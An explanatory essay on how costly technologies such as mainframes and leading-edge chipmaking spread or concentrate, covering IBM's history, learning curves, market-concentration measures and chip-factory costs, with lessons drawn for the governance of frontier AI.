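# Capital-intensive technologies that later spread: mainframes, uranium enrichment, spaceflight and the lessons for frontier AI

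## What does it mean for a costly technology to spread?

Mainframe computers, uranium enrichment and spaceflight were so expensive when they began in the mid-twentieth century that only a government or a very large company could build them. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is in a similar position now. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, puts five developers at the front of the field: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Cost is a major reason there are so few. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

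Because few firms build frontier AI systems, their development is "relatively legible to the law", as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, and governments can oversee it without first hiring many officials. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) similarly argues that because huge data centres are expensive to run, a regulator has few developers to watch and can leave the small, harmless ones alone. But the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that this concentration may give a handful of companies advantages that nobody can later undo.

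Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that overseeing the biggest spenders can address the most severe risks for a time, and that society's chance to prepare depends on the interval between the leaders finding a dangerous capability and less careful people acquiring it. Nobody can observe that interval in advance, but the histories of mainframes, uranium enrichment and spaceflight, which are much further along, offer some guide.

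Mainframes were room-sized computers that governments, banks and manufacturers bought or rented from the 1950s on, mostly from the American company IBM. Computing later spread to personal computers and phones, and IBM became less dominant. Uranium enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to the few per cent that most power reactors need, or to the far higher level that a bomb needs. The first enrichment plants were among the largest factories ever built. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates isotopes by weight, later made much smaller plants possible. Spaceflight began in 1957 with the Soviet satellite Sputnik, and for decades governments paid for almost every rocket. Launches have since become much cheaper, but one American company, SpaceX, now carries most of the mass that reaches orbit.

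Here, a technology spreads when more actors can make or use it. Whether mainframes, uranium enrichment and spaceflight have spread depends on what one counts.

### Making a technology and using it

About thirty countries run nuclear power reactors, and most of them buy fuel that someone else enriched. The use of enriched uranium has spread much further than its production, as has happened with many costly technologies.

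Economists have long distinguished a technology's spread among users from its spread among producers. In *A Model of Diffusion in the Production of an Innovation*, Gort and Konakayama (1978) examined only why the number of producers grows. They followed six products in the United States, including DDT, television sets and transistors, from about the time competitors began entering in large numbers until the number of firms peaked. Other firms' success encouraged entry, while existing firms' accumulated experience and goodwill discouraged it. Gort and Konakayama doubted that public policy could do much about either force. They thought it might have more influence over the earlier stage, when the pioneer is still alone in the market, but their data did not cover that stage. The sample is small, and none of the products cost nearly as much as a space programme.

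This distinction matters to the case for overseeing a few AI developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which outsiders can usually find. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less computing power, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. A regulator may therefore know every developer without knowing much about who uses the models.

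### Frontier cost and catch-up cost

Frontier cost is the cost of building the best system at a given time. Catch-up cost is the cost today of matching a level of capability that was once the best. The two can move in opposite directions. A cheap phone now outperforms any mainframe of the 1960s, while the fastest supercomputers cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pilz and colleagues explain how this happens with a simple model of AI training. A developer spends *i* dollars. Hardware turns the dollars into a number of computing operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), and algorithms turn the operations into performance, *p*:

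*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

As both functions improve over time, a fixed level of performance costs less each year (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Training a program to classify images from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements, so they have usually reached a higher level of performance by the time others match their earlier one.

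In this model, the leader's advantage shrinks only when extra performance stops being worth much. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a bigger budget brought almost no benefit. In stock trading and litigation, extra performance stays valuable because a slight edge over an opponent can be enough to win everything at stake.

Followers can also save money by not repeating the leader's mistakes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and a rival who already knows what works could skip many of those. It is less clear that rivals do, since final runs should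 then take up a larger share of their R&D computing budgets. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese company MiniMax, but only 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, another Chinese company.

### Barriers other than money

Many rich countries could pay for a centrifuge plant but have none, because they have agreed not to build one, cannot buy the parts or see no use for it. A fall in a technology's cost makes it easier to afford, but does not provide the knowledge, permission or motive to build it.

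Knowledge can be a serious obstacle at first. Pilz and colleagues note that a large stock of chips does not guarantee a good model, since training at that scale is a hard engineering problem that needs talented people. Over time, however, knowledge spreads. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts it with hardware. Two people cannot use the same computing power at the same moment, and whoever holds a chip can shut others out by disconnecting it, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

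Withholding permission therefore works better for objects than for ideas, which is one reason governments control the sale of nuclear materials. Motive is harder to pin down, and it can either limit or drive a technology's spread. Some countries could build a technology but don't care to, while others build it without any commercial reason. Terzi and Nicoli (2026) write in *From Sputnik to Starship* that spacefaring nations wanted to launch on their own rockets during the Cold War, whatever the cost. The price of a launch is therefore a poor guide to how many states built rockets in those years.

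### Why unit costs fall

Two mechanisms account for most of the fall in a technology's unit cost, and people often confuse them. Economies of scale lower the cost per unit as a machine, plant or firm gets larger. For example, a pipe twice as wide needs about twice as much steel but has room for four times as much oil. Learning lowers the cost per unit as producers gain experience. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles. A giant new factory has economies of scale before it has any production experience.

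If the learning rate stays constant, the arithmetic is short:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − rate)ⁿ

If a product costs $100 and has a learning rate of 20 per cent, its cost falls to $80 after cumulative output doubles once, $64 after two doublings and about $51 after three. Ten doublings bring it to just under $11, but by then the industry has made 1,024 times as many units as it had at the start. The early cuts therefore come quickly, while the later ones need enormous output.

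Solar panels are the example in Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, which gives them a learning rate of about 20 per cent. Installed capacity doubled nearly 21 times between 1976 and 2019, and the price fell from $106 to $0.38 a watt. Small differences in the rate add up over that many doublings. At 20 per cent the formula predicts a price of about $1, and it takes a rate nearer 24 per cent to reach 38 cents. (A footnote to the article derives 19.3 per cent from the same two endpoints, through a slip in the algebra.)

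A correlation between output and price does not show which causes the other, since a lower price also makes people buy more. Our World in Data describes a study by François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer that avoids this problem by examining weapons in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war rather than on price. Prices fell as production experience grew, and the decline slowed again after the war. This is good evidence that production experience lowers costs, at least for wartime arms, but bicycles, fridges and coal power plants show no such steady decline.

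The rate at which costs fall across a whole industry can also reflect more than learning. Terzi and Nicoli find that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell by 21.2 per cent with each doubling of total payload, but by only about 6 per cent within a single family of rockets. Much of the difference came from payloads moving to cheaper rockets.

The number of producers depends a lot on who benefits from falling costs. Economies of scale favour whoever can pay for the largest plant. Learning favours the firm that has made the most, unless its knowledge leaks and lowers rivals' costs too. Gort and Konakayama expected rapid technical change to help newcomers enter by making old experience less valuable, but they found no clear effect on entry when they measured technical change by counting patents and product improvements.

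### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of an activity held by its largest producer or few largest producers. Counting producers is the crudest way to judge it, and the result depends on which producers one includes. In 2024 *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* put the number of organisations at the AI frontier in the tens, while Epoch AI now tracks five.

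Market shares are more informative than the number of firms, because ten equal firms are very different from one giant and nine small firms. Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. In the example on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page, a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent scores 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero.

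A share figure also has to specify the total it is measured against. The five leading AI developers hold nearly all of the frontier by definition, yet Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 they together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Cloud customers and other businesses used the rest.

Follower lag measures the time between the leader reaching a capability and another actor matching it, which counts and shares do not show. Its length depends on how the capability is defined. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States put its first satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit at the end of the following January, a lag of just under four months. But Explorer 1 weighed about 14 kilograms and Sputnik about 84, so if the capability is putting 84 kilograms into orbit, the lag was longer.

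### When prices fall and producers disappear

It is tempting to treat a falling price as proof that a technology is spreading. An invented example shows why that can go wrong.

Suppose ten workshops each make 100 machines a year. A workshop costs $200,000 and lasts ten years, which adds $200 to the cost of every machine, and labour and materials add another $700. Each machine therefore costs $900 to make, and it sells for $1,000. Then someone designs a factory that costs $2 million, also lasts ten years, and needs only $40 of labour and materials per machine. Each machine costs $60 to make if the factory produces 10,000 a year, or $80 if it produces 5,000. The price drops to $100, and any workshop that stays open loses $800 on every sale. Three of the ten owners can raise $2 million for a factory, and the other seven close.

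| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per machine | $1,000 | $100 |
| Machines sold per year | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Producers | 10 | 3 |
| Largest producer's share | 10% | 50% |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman Index | 1,000 | 3,750 |

The price has fallen by 90 per cent and buyers get twenty times as many machines, so use has spread. But production has concentrated, because the design that made the machines cheap also made the factory expensive. A newcomer now needs $2 million instead of $200,000.

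This has happened in enough real industries that economists have a name for it, the shakeout. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) examines four sharp shakeouts in the United States, in cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin. The tyre industry lost a large share of its firms in the 1920s, and *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) traces the losses to one invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which raised the best size for a plant. Car sales do not appear to explain the losses. Other important tyre-making inventions were not followed by a wave of closures, apparently because none raised the best plant size enough.

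Space launch also combines a falling price with a dominant producer, though this does not show that scale is the cause. The average cost of reaching orbit fell by 96 per cent between 1960 and 2025, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040* (2026), and SpaceX now carries roughly 80 per cent of the payload launched each year.

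## How did IBM come to dominate computers, and what weakened its hold?

In 1952 IBM had about 90 per cent of American sales of tabulating machines, which read punched cards and totalled the figures on them, according to the Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Joint Motion to Modify the 1956 Final Judgment* (1996). Computers were replacing these machines, so IBM's existing customers were the natural buyers. Remington Rand, the maker of the Univac, led the computer market as the 1950s began, but by 1955 IBM had more computers installed.

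The computer market was small in the early 1950s, when all American computer firms together took in less than $200 million a year. *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* (Wu, 2023), a reappraisal of the main antitrust case against IBM, says the company's cheapest computer in the 1960s cost over $100,000 and its larger ones cost millions.

### The System/360

By 1961 IBM had about two-thirds of the American computer market, according to the Computer History Museum's *IBM System/360*, but it sold five separate product lines that did not work together. A customer who outgrew one computer had to scrap its programs and write new ones for the next, and there were no software companies to buy them from.

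That year IBM sent a task force to a motel in Greenwich, Connecticut, to plan the next generation. After six months of argument, the company decided to replace all five lines with a single family of computers that could all run the same programs. It announced the System/360 on 7 April 1964, with six processor models, the fastest about fifty times as fast as the slowest. A customer could now start with a small machine and move to a larger one without rewriting its programs, and IBM took more than 1,000 orders in the first month.

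IBM puts the project's cost at $5 billion over four years, twice the company's 1962 revenue of $2.5 billion. Neither IBM nor the museum divides the sum between design, programming and factories, so it is only a rough guide to what designing the best computers of the day cost. Still, few rivals could have matched it. Reason's *IBM* (1974) reported that plaintiffs in the antitrust suits of the time claimed IBM spent over $200 million a year on research and development, more than the value of any other company's computer shipments.

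### What IBM's market share measured

Estimates of IBM's share in the 1960s and 1970s run from about 65 to over 80 per cent, largely because they measure different things. The most detailed figures come from a lawsuit against IBM by Greyhound Computer Corporation, which bought computers from manufacturers and leased them to users. The trial judge ended the case before a jury could consider it, but a federal appeals court revived the main claims in *Greyhound Computer Corporation, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation* (Browning, 1977). Because no jury had weighed the evidence, the appeals court had to read it in the light most favourable to Greyhound, so its figures are what a jury could have believed.

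| IBM's share | Date | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two-thirds | 1961 | The American market, with no measure given | Computer History Museum |
| 82.5%, 75.1%, 64.7% | 1964, 1967, 1970 | All revenue from leasing general-purpose commercial computers | Browning |
| 83.7%, 78.9%, 77.7% | 1964, 1967, 1970 | The same revenue, counting only the eight main manufacturers | Browning |
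| About 80% | No year given | Dollar value of general-purpose systems in use | Browning |
| About 70% | Case filed in 1969 | Annual revenue from general-purpose digital computers, by the government's estimate | Wu |
| About 70%, once as high as 90% | 1974 | The mainframe market, as the companies and officials suing IBM described it | Reason |

IBM's share of all leasing revenue fell by almost 18 percentage points between 1964 and 1970, while its share of the revenue collected by the eight manufacturers fell by only 6. Dividing the first share by the second gives the manufacturers' combined share of leasing revenue, which fell from nearly 99 per cent in 1964 to about 83 per cent in 1970. The rest went to other firms, many of them probably leasing companies like Greyhound, which owned a lot of IBM equipment, so IBM was losing rent on computers it had built.

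The market was very concentrated on any of these measures. A 70 per cent share alone puts the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index at 4,900 or more. No other company had more than 4 per cent of leasing revenue, so IBM could spread the cost of designing a range of computers over at least sixteen times as much business as its nearest rival could.

### Why rivals failed head-on

IBM's seven main competitors in the mid-1960s were small enough to be called the seven dwarfs: Burroughs, Univac, NCR, Control Data, General Electric, RCA and Honeywell. According to Wu, some of them looked for markets that IBM had left open. Univac sold cheaper machines, and Control Data built supercomputers faster than anything IBM offered. General Electric and RCA competed with IBM directly, and both left the business after heavy losses.

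Customers' own software tied them to IBM much more firmly than their contracts did, because programs written for an IBM machine would not run on a Univac. For years the contracts were leases of only 90 days at a time. Browning cites evidence that changing manufacturers could be prohibitively expensive and that IBM charged 5 to 15 per cent more than the best of its competitors. An IBM senior vice president testified that the company could raise the rent on some models without a proportionate loss of business.

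To illustrate how this worked with invented figures, suppose IBM charges $110,000 a year for a system and a rival charges $100,000 for one just as good. Switching saves the customer $10,000 a year. New generations of computer came out in 1952, 1958, 1964 and 1970, so the customer can expect to use the machine for about six years before replacing it, saving $60,000 in total. If rewriting its payroll, billing and stock programs would cost more than that, the customer stays with IBM unless the rival cuts its price so far that it earns very little.

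The System/360 strengthened IBM's hold but also put it at risk for a while, because customers with older IBM machines had to change systems anyway and could have switched to a competitor. IBM reduced this risk by designing the Model 30, the smallest of the first models, to imitate its popular 1401 so that old programs still ran.

Sales and service mattered too. IBM sold hardware, software, peripherals such as disk drives and printers, and technical help as one package, and competitors had to match all of it. The firms suing IBM complained about its salesmanship and its grip on computer training, which suggests that both gave it an advantage.

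IBM replied that the industry was young, that anyone could enter it and that competition had cut its revenue by $220 million between 1968 and 1969 and by another $150 million the year after. But it had told its shareholders that cyclical purchasing and a weak economy caused the decline. Browning also doubted that rapid technical change protects customers from a monopoly, because such change can just as easily favour the biggest firm.

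### Grosch's law

Buyers had another reason to want one big computer instead of several small ones. In 1953 the computing pioneer Herb Grosch proposed that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, one must do it a hundred times as fast. People usually state Grosch's law the other way round, as a rule that computing power rises with the square of cost:

*P* = *k* × *C*²

Here *P* is the computer's power, *C* is its cost and *k* is a constant that depends on the technology of the day. If a $1 million machine does one unit of work an hour, a $4 million machine does 4², or 16. Sixteen small machines would do the same work for $16 million, so the large machine does each unit at a quarter of the cost.

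The law compares machines on sale at the same time, so it is separate from the yearly fall in the price of computing. It gives an organisation good reason to put all its work on one central computer, but no reason to buy that computer from IBM, whose machines were slower than Control Data's. IBM benefited mainly because the law made small computers look like bad value, and a new company could afford to design only small ones.

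The evidence behind Grosch's law was thin. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalls plotting the original points on a scrap of graph paper in 1949 or 1950. They included log tables, desk calculators, punched-card machines and a few early computers whose costs were guesses.

Kenneth Knight made the first large test of Grosch's law, using data on computers launched between 1944 and 1967. Derek Jones re-examines part of that data in The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems*. For 1953 to 1961, Knight fitted a single slope to all the years together, and the result was close to Grosch's law. When Jones fits each year separately, the results no longer match the law. Knight also found that the law did not hold for machines launched between 1963 and 1967.

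By the 1980s small computers had become a serious alternative to mainframes, so whether Grosch's law held mattered to anyone deciding whether to centralise. *Grosch's law re-revisited* (Ein-Dor, 1985) sorted computers into groups by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A bigger mainframe was still better value than a smaller one, but that was no longer a reason to choose a mainframe over a minicomputer. *Economies of scale in computing* (Mendelson, 1987) found no economies of scale at all. With constant returns, a $4 million machine does the work of four $1 million machines, so a customer saves nothing by centralising.

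These studies use the prices that customers paid, because there are no reliable figures on what early computers cost to design and build, and statistical methods cannot correct for this. Grosch admits that manufacturers used his law to set prices, which made it partly "a self-fulfilling prophecy". IBM had the freedom to do this. Witnesses in the Greyhound case said that it priced its machines to earn a 30 per cent profit and never set a price simply to meet competition. If IBM priced large computers to look like bargains, buyers gained by choosing them whether or not they were cheaper to make. Grosch's law may therefore reflect IBM's pricing more than the cost of making computers.

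Grosch also defended it by arguing that a cheap small computer soon needs disks, memory, printers and software, and is then no longer cheap. That was a fair description of 1970s machines, but the extra equipment became cheaper too.

### Entry through the side door

The companies that eventually weakened IBM started in other parts of the computer market, not in mainframes. Economists call this indirect entry, in which a firm grows in a new segment where the leader's strengths matter little and challenges the leader only later. The Greyhound record describes an early stage of this process, when newcomers "avoided direct confrontation with IBM" and filled gaps in the market.

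Minicomputers were the first challenge to IBM's dominance. Gordon Bell, who designed several of them, explains in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008) that engineers used each improvement in components to build either a faster machine for the same price or the smallest machine that would still be useful. In the early 1960s the second approach produced the LINC, a computer for one laboratory scientist, and a series of small machines from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) that mostly went inside other equipment. An engineer who wanted to control an instrument had no use for IBM's accounting software and could often do without its service staff, so a small company could compete for that customer.

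The microprocessor, a complete processor on a single chip, opened the next segment of the computer market. Intel made its first one in 1971 for a calculator. Hobbyists could buy a computer kit built around a later model in 1975, and by 1977 Apple, Commodore and Radio Shack were selling computers for homes and classrooms. In 1979 the spreadsheet VisiCalc gave office workers a reason to buy an Apple II. These were personal purchases, often too small for a company's computing department to care about.

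Small computers also improved faster than large ones because manufacturers sold far more of them. Bell puts the learning rate at 10 to 15 per cent, so a machine that sells in millions gets cheaper much sooner than one that sells in thousands.

In the last step, the newcomers entered IBM's own business. By the mid-1980s engineers could combine several microprocessors in one computer, and networks let many computers share a job. In the client/server arrangement, desktop machines (the clients) dealt with the user while larger microprocessor-based machines (the servers) held the data. Programs for payroll, airline reservations or bank accounts, which had needed a mainframe, could in principle run on a group of small machines. Bell dates the displacement of minicomputers, whose makers had started the process, to about 1990 and that of mainframes to about 1995.

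### When customers switched, and why so slowly

"Displacement" is a strong word for what mainframe customers did at first. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) used surveys of more than 10,000 computer sites, over half of all mainframe users in the United States, to compare 1984 to 1986, when the market was mature and stable, with 1989 to 1991, when client/server was new and largely unproven.

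Bresnahan and Greenstein counted the sites that increased their mainframe capacity, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and kept the increase for at least two years. The proportion fell from 33 per cent in the earlier period to 25 per cent in the later one, so about a quarter of the expected expansion did not happen. A recession explains some of the shortfall, but they estimate that even after allowing for it, more than 1,400 mainframe projects were missing across the country.

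IBM and its rivals lost sales because customers put off buying mainframes while they waited for client/server systems, which could not yet do the work. Few customers moved real work to client/server before 1993, and hardly any switched between IBM-type mainframes and other makes.

Bresnahan and Greenstein then asked which customers had waited to leave mainframes. If cheap hardware was the only attraction of client/server, mainframe makers should have lost the power to charge any customer high prices, since every customer now had a substitute. Another popular theory was that client/server would combine the power of a mainframe with the ease of a personal computer. In that case, the organisations with the most cumbersome systems, where users waited months for a new report, should have been the keenest to leave. But those organisations also had the most to rearrange, so they should have been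 the last to leave if the cost of rearranging mattered more than the benefits.

Sites whose software showed that they used their mainframes mostly for scientific calculation held back most from buying more capacity. They bought about 6 MIPS less than sites that did ordinary data processing, when the average expansion was only a little over 8 MIPS. Sites running very large databases or communications systems on very large machines had the most complicated systems, and they held back least and kept buying mainframes. The customers preparing to leave were the ones with the simplest needs.

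This supports the view that customers' own switching costs set the pace. Companies had to reorganise their work around a new system, and they often ran the old and new systems side by side for a while to be safe. About half of all increases in the number of mainframes at a site had been reversed a year later. In related work, Bresnahan and Greenstein estimate that customers treated about four-fifths of the cost of a large computing project as unrecoverable.

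Their most surprising finding is that sites with a lot of IBM's own software, or with programs that ran on only one make of computer, were no more reluctant than other sites to move to client/server. That seems to contradict the Greyhound evidence about the cost of leaving IBM, but both can be true. An IBM customer switching to Univac in 1968 would have had to rewrite programs just to end up with a similar mainframe. Moving to client/server in 1991 meant rebuilding the system whichever company supplied the parts, and customers may have expected IBM to supply some of them. The estimates are also imprecise for most kinds of software, and they stop in 1991, before many customers had switched.

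IBM's mainframe market shrank but remained very profitable per sale. The customers who least needed a mainframe left first, so those who stayed had the strongest need, and the price of mainframe computing fell no faster than before. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded that most mainframe brands were still monopolies, with fewer customers. Customers also left slowly, which gave IBM several years to adapt.

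### What weakened IBM

Cheaper chips explain why small computers became good enough to compete with mainframes, but not why companies other than IBM made most of the money from them. The Justice Department calculated that one MIPS of mainframe capacity cost $1.3 million in 1972 and less than $50,000 in 1996, and small computers improved even faster. Without these advances, the networks of the 1990s could not have done a mainframe's work. But IBM had access to the same advances, and by 1996 it was building its mainframes with the type of circuit found in microprocessors.

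IBM faced American antitrust pressure throughout this period. The government sued in 1952 over tabulating machines, and the 1956 settlement also covered computers so that it would not immediately be out of date. IBM had preferred to rent out its machines and keep control of them, but now it had to offer them for sale on terms comparable to renting. It also had to supply parts and manuals to owners and independent repairers. These requirements were meant to create a market in used IBM machines that would compete with new ones.

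The 1956 settlement gave rise to a leasing business that the government had not expected. Firms such as Greyhound bought IBM computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged. IBM responded by cutting the discount it gave on older equipment. Until late 1963 the price of a machine fell by 10 per cent for every year since its launch, down to a quarter of the original. For the System/360, IBM allowed only a single reduction of 12 per cent after the first year. Browning thought a jury could infer that IBM had meant to hurt the leasing companies. The settlement took revenue away from IBM, but it did not reduce customers' dependence on IBM's designs, because the leasing companies were renting out IBM's computers.

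The bigger case began on 17 January 1969, the last full business day of the Johnson administration, according to a newspaper report of the time, *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market*. The government accused IBM of giving software away to protect its hardware, selling some machines without profit to drive off competitors, and announcing products that it did not expect to deliver on time. It wanted to break the company up. According to History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn*, the trial opened in May 1975 and the government dropped the case in January 1982. The government conceded that it could not prove that IBM owed its dominance to illegal conduct.

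Many lawyers regard the case as a fiasco, but Wu argues that it changed the industry even though it never reached a verdict. For thirteen years, IBM's managers behaved as though a policeman stood beside them. Wu cites a journalist's account that lawyers decided what people could say in meetings and that developers could not buy a competitor's machine to study it. In his view, the most important change was that IBM began charging separately for software in 1969.

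Until then, IBM's programs came with the computer, so independent software companies had to compete with something that appeared to be free. Separate prices gave them a chance to sell better programs to IBM customers. Greyhound, though, listed the change among IBM's attacks on leasing companies, because separate charges for services altered the terms on which Greyhound bought its computers. IBM called the change good for competition. It may well have helped software firms and hurt leasing companies.

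*System Error*, an article in the *AEI Journal on Government and Society*, argues against the lawsuit on the grounds that it gave IBM a reason to keep its prices high and let customers go, since losing market share improved its chances of ending the suit. The article cites studies showing that IBM charged more than other mainframe makers in 1967 and 1971. But the suit did not begin until 1969, although investigators were at work by 1967, and a company whose customers find it hard to leave can charge a premium without a lawsuit. Wu and the article agree that the case changed IBM's behaviour, but neither can show how much of its decline would have happened anyway, and Wu says that many other things were going on in the late 1970s.

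Makers of compatible products took business from IBM. Because IBM published clear specifications for the System/360, companies such as Memorex and Telex could sell disk and tape drives that plugged into it, often with better performance at a lower price. Amdahl Corporation, whose founder Gene Amdahl had been the System/360's chief architect, sold whole mainframes that ran IBM's software. This competition held prices down, but Amdahl's customers still depended on IBM for the operating system, and IBM could change the licence fee at short notice.

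IBM's own choices made the personal computer market different. When IBM entered it in 1981, it used an Intel processor and a Microsoft operating system, and hundreds of companies then built compatible machines. They competed with IBM as Amdahl had, but this time IBM did not own the piece they all needed. Wu suspects that IBM avoided exclusive contracts and made no attempt to take over Microsoft because it feared the antitrust case. That is plausible, since the case was still in court when the PC went on sale, but a company in a hurry to enter a new market might have done the same. Bell believes the Intel chip held the PC back by a decade because it could address so little memory.

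These choices did not hurt the mainframe business immediately. Companies kept buying mainframes in the mid-1980s as clones spread through their offices, and in 1989 products descended from the System/360 still brought in more than half of IBM's revenue. The damage came when networks of small computers, many built from the same Intel and Microsoft parts as the clones, began to look capable of mainframe work. IBM's 1981 decisions mattered so much because they left Intel and Microsoft owning those parts.

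### Did IBM lose the mainframe?

By 1991 many observers had declared the mainframe dead and wondered whether IBM would survive. In 1996 the Justice Department thought those reports exaggerated. IBM was still the leading manufacturer of mainframes, and Amdahl was its main competitor among makers of compatible machines. IBM estimated that customers had written more than a trillion lines of their own code for its system. But the department expected IBM's power over prices to shrink further, and it agreed to end the 1956 restrictions in stages by 2001.

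Most of IBM's competitors in the mainframe market have since left it. Amdahl gave up making IBM-compatible mainframes around 2000, and Fujitsu, which owned Amdahl, announced in 2022 that it would stop selling its own mainframes by 2030. IBM released a new generation, the z17, in 2025.

IBM never really lost the mainframe market, and its hold on what remains may be tighter than it was in 1970. But the rest of the computer industry grew alongside it. By 1996 more than 50,000 firms sold computer hardware, software and services, and the industry's annual revenue exceeded $300 billion, more than 1,500 times its level in the early 1950s. Most of that growth came from products that nobody sold in 1964.

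## Did computing stay spread out?

More than two billion personal computers are in use worldwide, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), and billions of people own a phone. All of these devices need processors, but only three companies now have a factory for the most advanced chips, down from 25 in 2002 and 2003.

### The rising price of a chip factory

A processor is a small piece of silicon carrying up to billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Chipmakers have improved processors mainly by shrinking the transistors. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains that each new generation of manufacturing traditionally made the smallest feature on a chip about 30 per cent narrower. That halves the area of a transistor, so the same silicon holds twice as many. According to figures Intel gave its shareholders, its cost of processing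 a square millimetre of silicon rose about two and a half times between 2002 and 2014, but its cost per transistor fell by 89 per cent because each transistor took up much less area.

The cheap transistors came from increasingly expensive factories. A factory for the newest generation of chips cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the American think tank ICLE that argues against antitrust intervention in the industry. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) originally planned to spend $65 billion on three factories in Arizona, or nearly $22 billion each. Chipmakers joke that the price of a factory doubles every four years. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* found a slower rise of 11 per cent a year over 25 years, which doubles the price in a little under seven years.

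| Date | Cost of a new leading-edge factory | Companies with one |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | A few million dollars | No count |
| 2002–2003 | Low billions of dollars | 25 |
| 2014–2017 | About $7 billion (2017 estimate for the next generation) | 4 |
| 2025–2026 | $10–20 billion or more | 3 |

The four companies in the third row were Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation in 2018 because it thought the likely returns did not justify the risk. The other three started making "2nm-class" chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

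The count of three is generous, because Samsung has had trouble getting enough working chips out of each batch and Intel does not expect to match the industry's best on this until 2027. Generation names are also only a rough guide to which companies have caught up. Wong and Plummer (2023) warn that different companies' nanometre figures are not directly comparable, and that Intel's 10nm chips are roughly equivalent to what TSMC calls 7nm.

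### One supplier of lithography machines

Much of the money goes on lithography, the step that uses light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer detail. For years the industry could not get below 193 nanometres, so it found other ways to print finer detail, such as shining the light through liquid or exposing the same layer several times. It then moved to extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which needed new light sources and optics.

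Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Its newest model costs more than $400 million, and a factory needs many machines of different kinds.

Because Intel adopted EUV late, by 2020 it had lost a technical lead that it had held for decades. It had tried to make its 10nm generation with the older light while TSMC and Samsung invested in EUV. ICLE thinks Intel's choice was reasonable at the time, since EUV required expensive changes elsewhere in the factory and might not have paid off.

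ICLE also argues that ASML's high profits come from technology that others cannot easily copy, not from an attempt to restrict output. That plausibly explains how ASML became the only supplier, but the three leading chipmakers still cannot buy the machine from anyone else.

### Why so few companies can keep up

A factory is a fixed cost, which a company pays however many chips it sells. The fixed costs of leading-edge chipmaking, including process development, rose by about 13 per cent a year in the early 2000s, while the chip market grew by about 5 per cent. After ten years at those rates, fixed costs would be 3.4 times as high and sales 1.6 times as high, so each dollar of sales would have to cover about twice as much fixed cost.

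A company can escape this squeeze by taking over the sales of competitors that drop out. If 25 equal companies become four, the average share rises from 4 to 25 per cent. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* calculates that this adds 14 per cent a year to the survivors' sales over the period, which together with market growth is more than enough to pay for the new factories. But the companies were far from equal. Intel already had a dominant share and could not grow this way, and in about a decade its fixed costs rose from 60 to over 100 per cent of its variable costs.

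The article projected that, if these trends continued, the leading edge would have room for only one manufacturer between 2026 and 2032. It argued that the trends therefore could not continue, and predicted that manufacturers would slow down. There are still three manufacturers at the leading edge, partly because demand grew much faster than 5 per cent a year. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports that the ten largest contract chipmakers, which make chips that other companies design, took in nearly $53.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 11.5 per cent in three months. That is an annual rate of over $210 billion, compared with sales of $343 billion for the entire chip industry in 2016.

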